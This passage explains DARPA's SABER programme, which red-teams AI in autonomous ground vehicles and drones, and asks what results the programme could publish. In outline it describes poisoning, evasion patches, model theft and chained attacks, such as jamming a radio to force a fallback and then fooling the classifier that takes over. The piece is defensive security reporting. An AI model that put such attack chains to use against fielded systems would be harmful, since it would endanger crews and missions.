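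DARPA is trying to fill the gap with a programme called SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. According to its programme page, researchers have usually tested poisoning, evasion patches and model theft under much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who runs the programme, told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm. He presented the programme to possible bidders in March 2025 (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

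DARPA's solicitation *HR001125S0009 SABER* aims to build a model red team and a method that the armed forces can use in operational testing. It covers autonomous ground and air systems and asks for tools to measure how AI's particular vulnerabilities affect operations. According to the answers to bidders in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), three groups of contractors form the red team. Another group supplies details of the ground vehicles and drones, but provides some of those details only after the exercises have been planned.

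This approach is better suited to testing automated responses than running a classifier on stored images. In an exercise with a whole vehicle, a red team can see whether an attack triggers the response, how the crew reacts and what happens to the mission. It can also combine attacks, for example by jamming the radio to force a fallback and then fooling the classifier that takes over. But the programme focuses on vulnerabilities unique to AI, whereas a fallback can also fail because of an ordinary timer or a badly chosen threshold.

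DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER's exercises as of December 2026. It may keep the most useful ones secret, since a list of successful attacks on fielded weapons would help an enemy. It could still publish how many systems the team tested, how long the attacks took and how often an automated response reduced the damage, without revealing how any attack worked.
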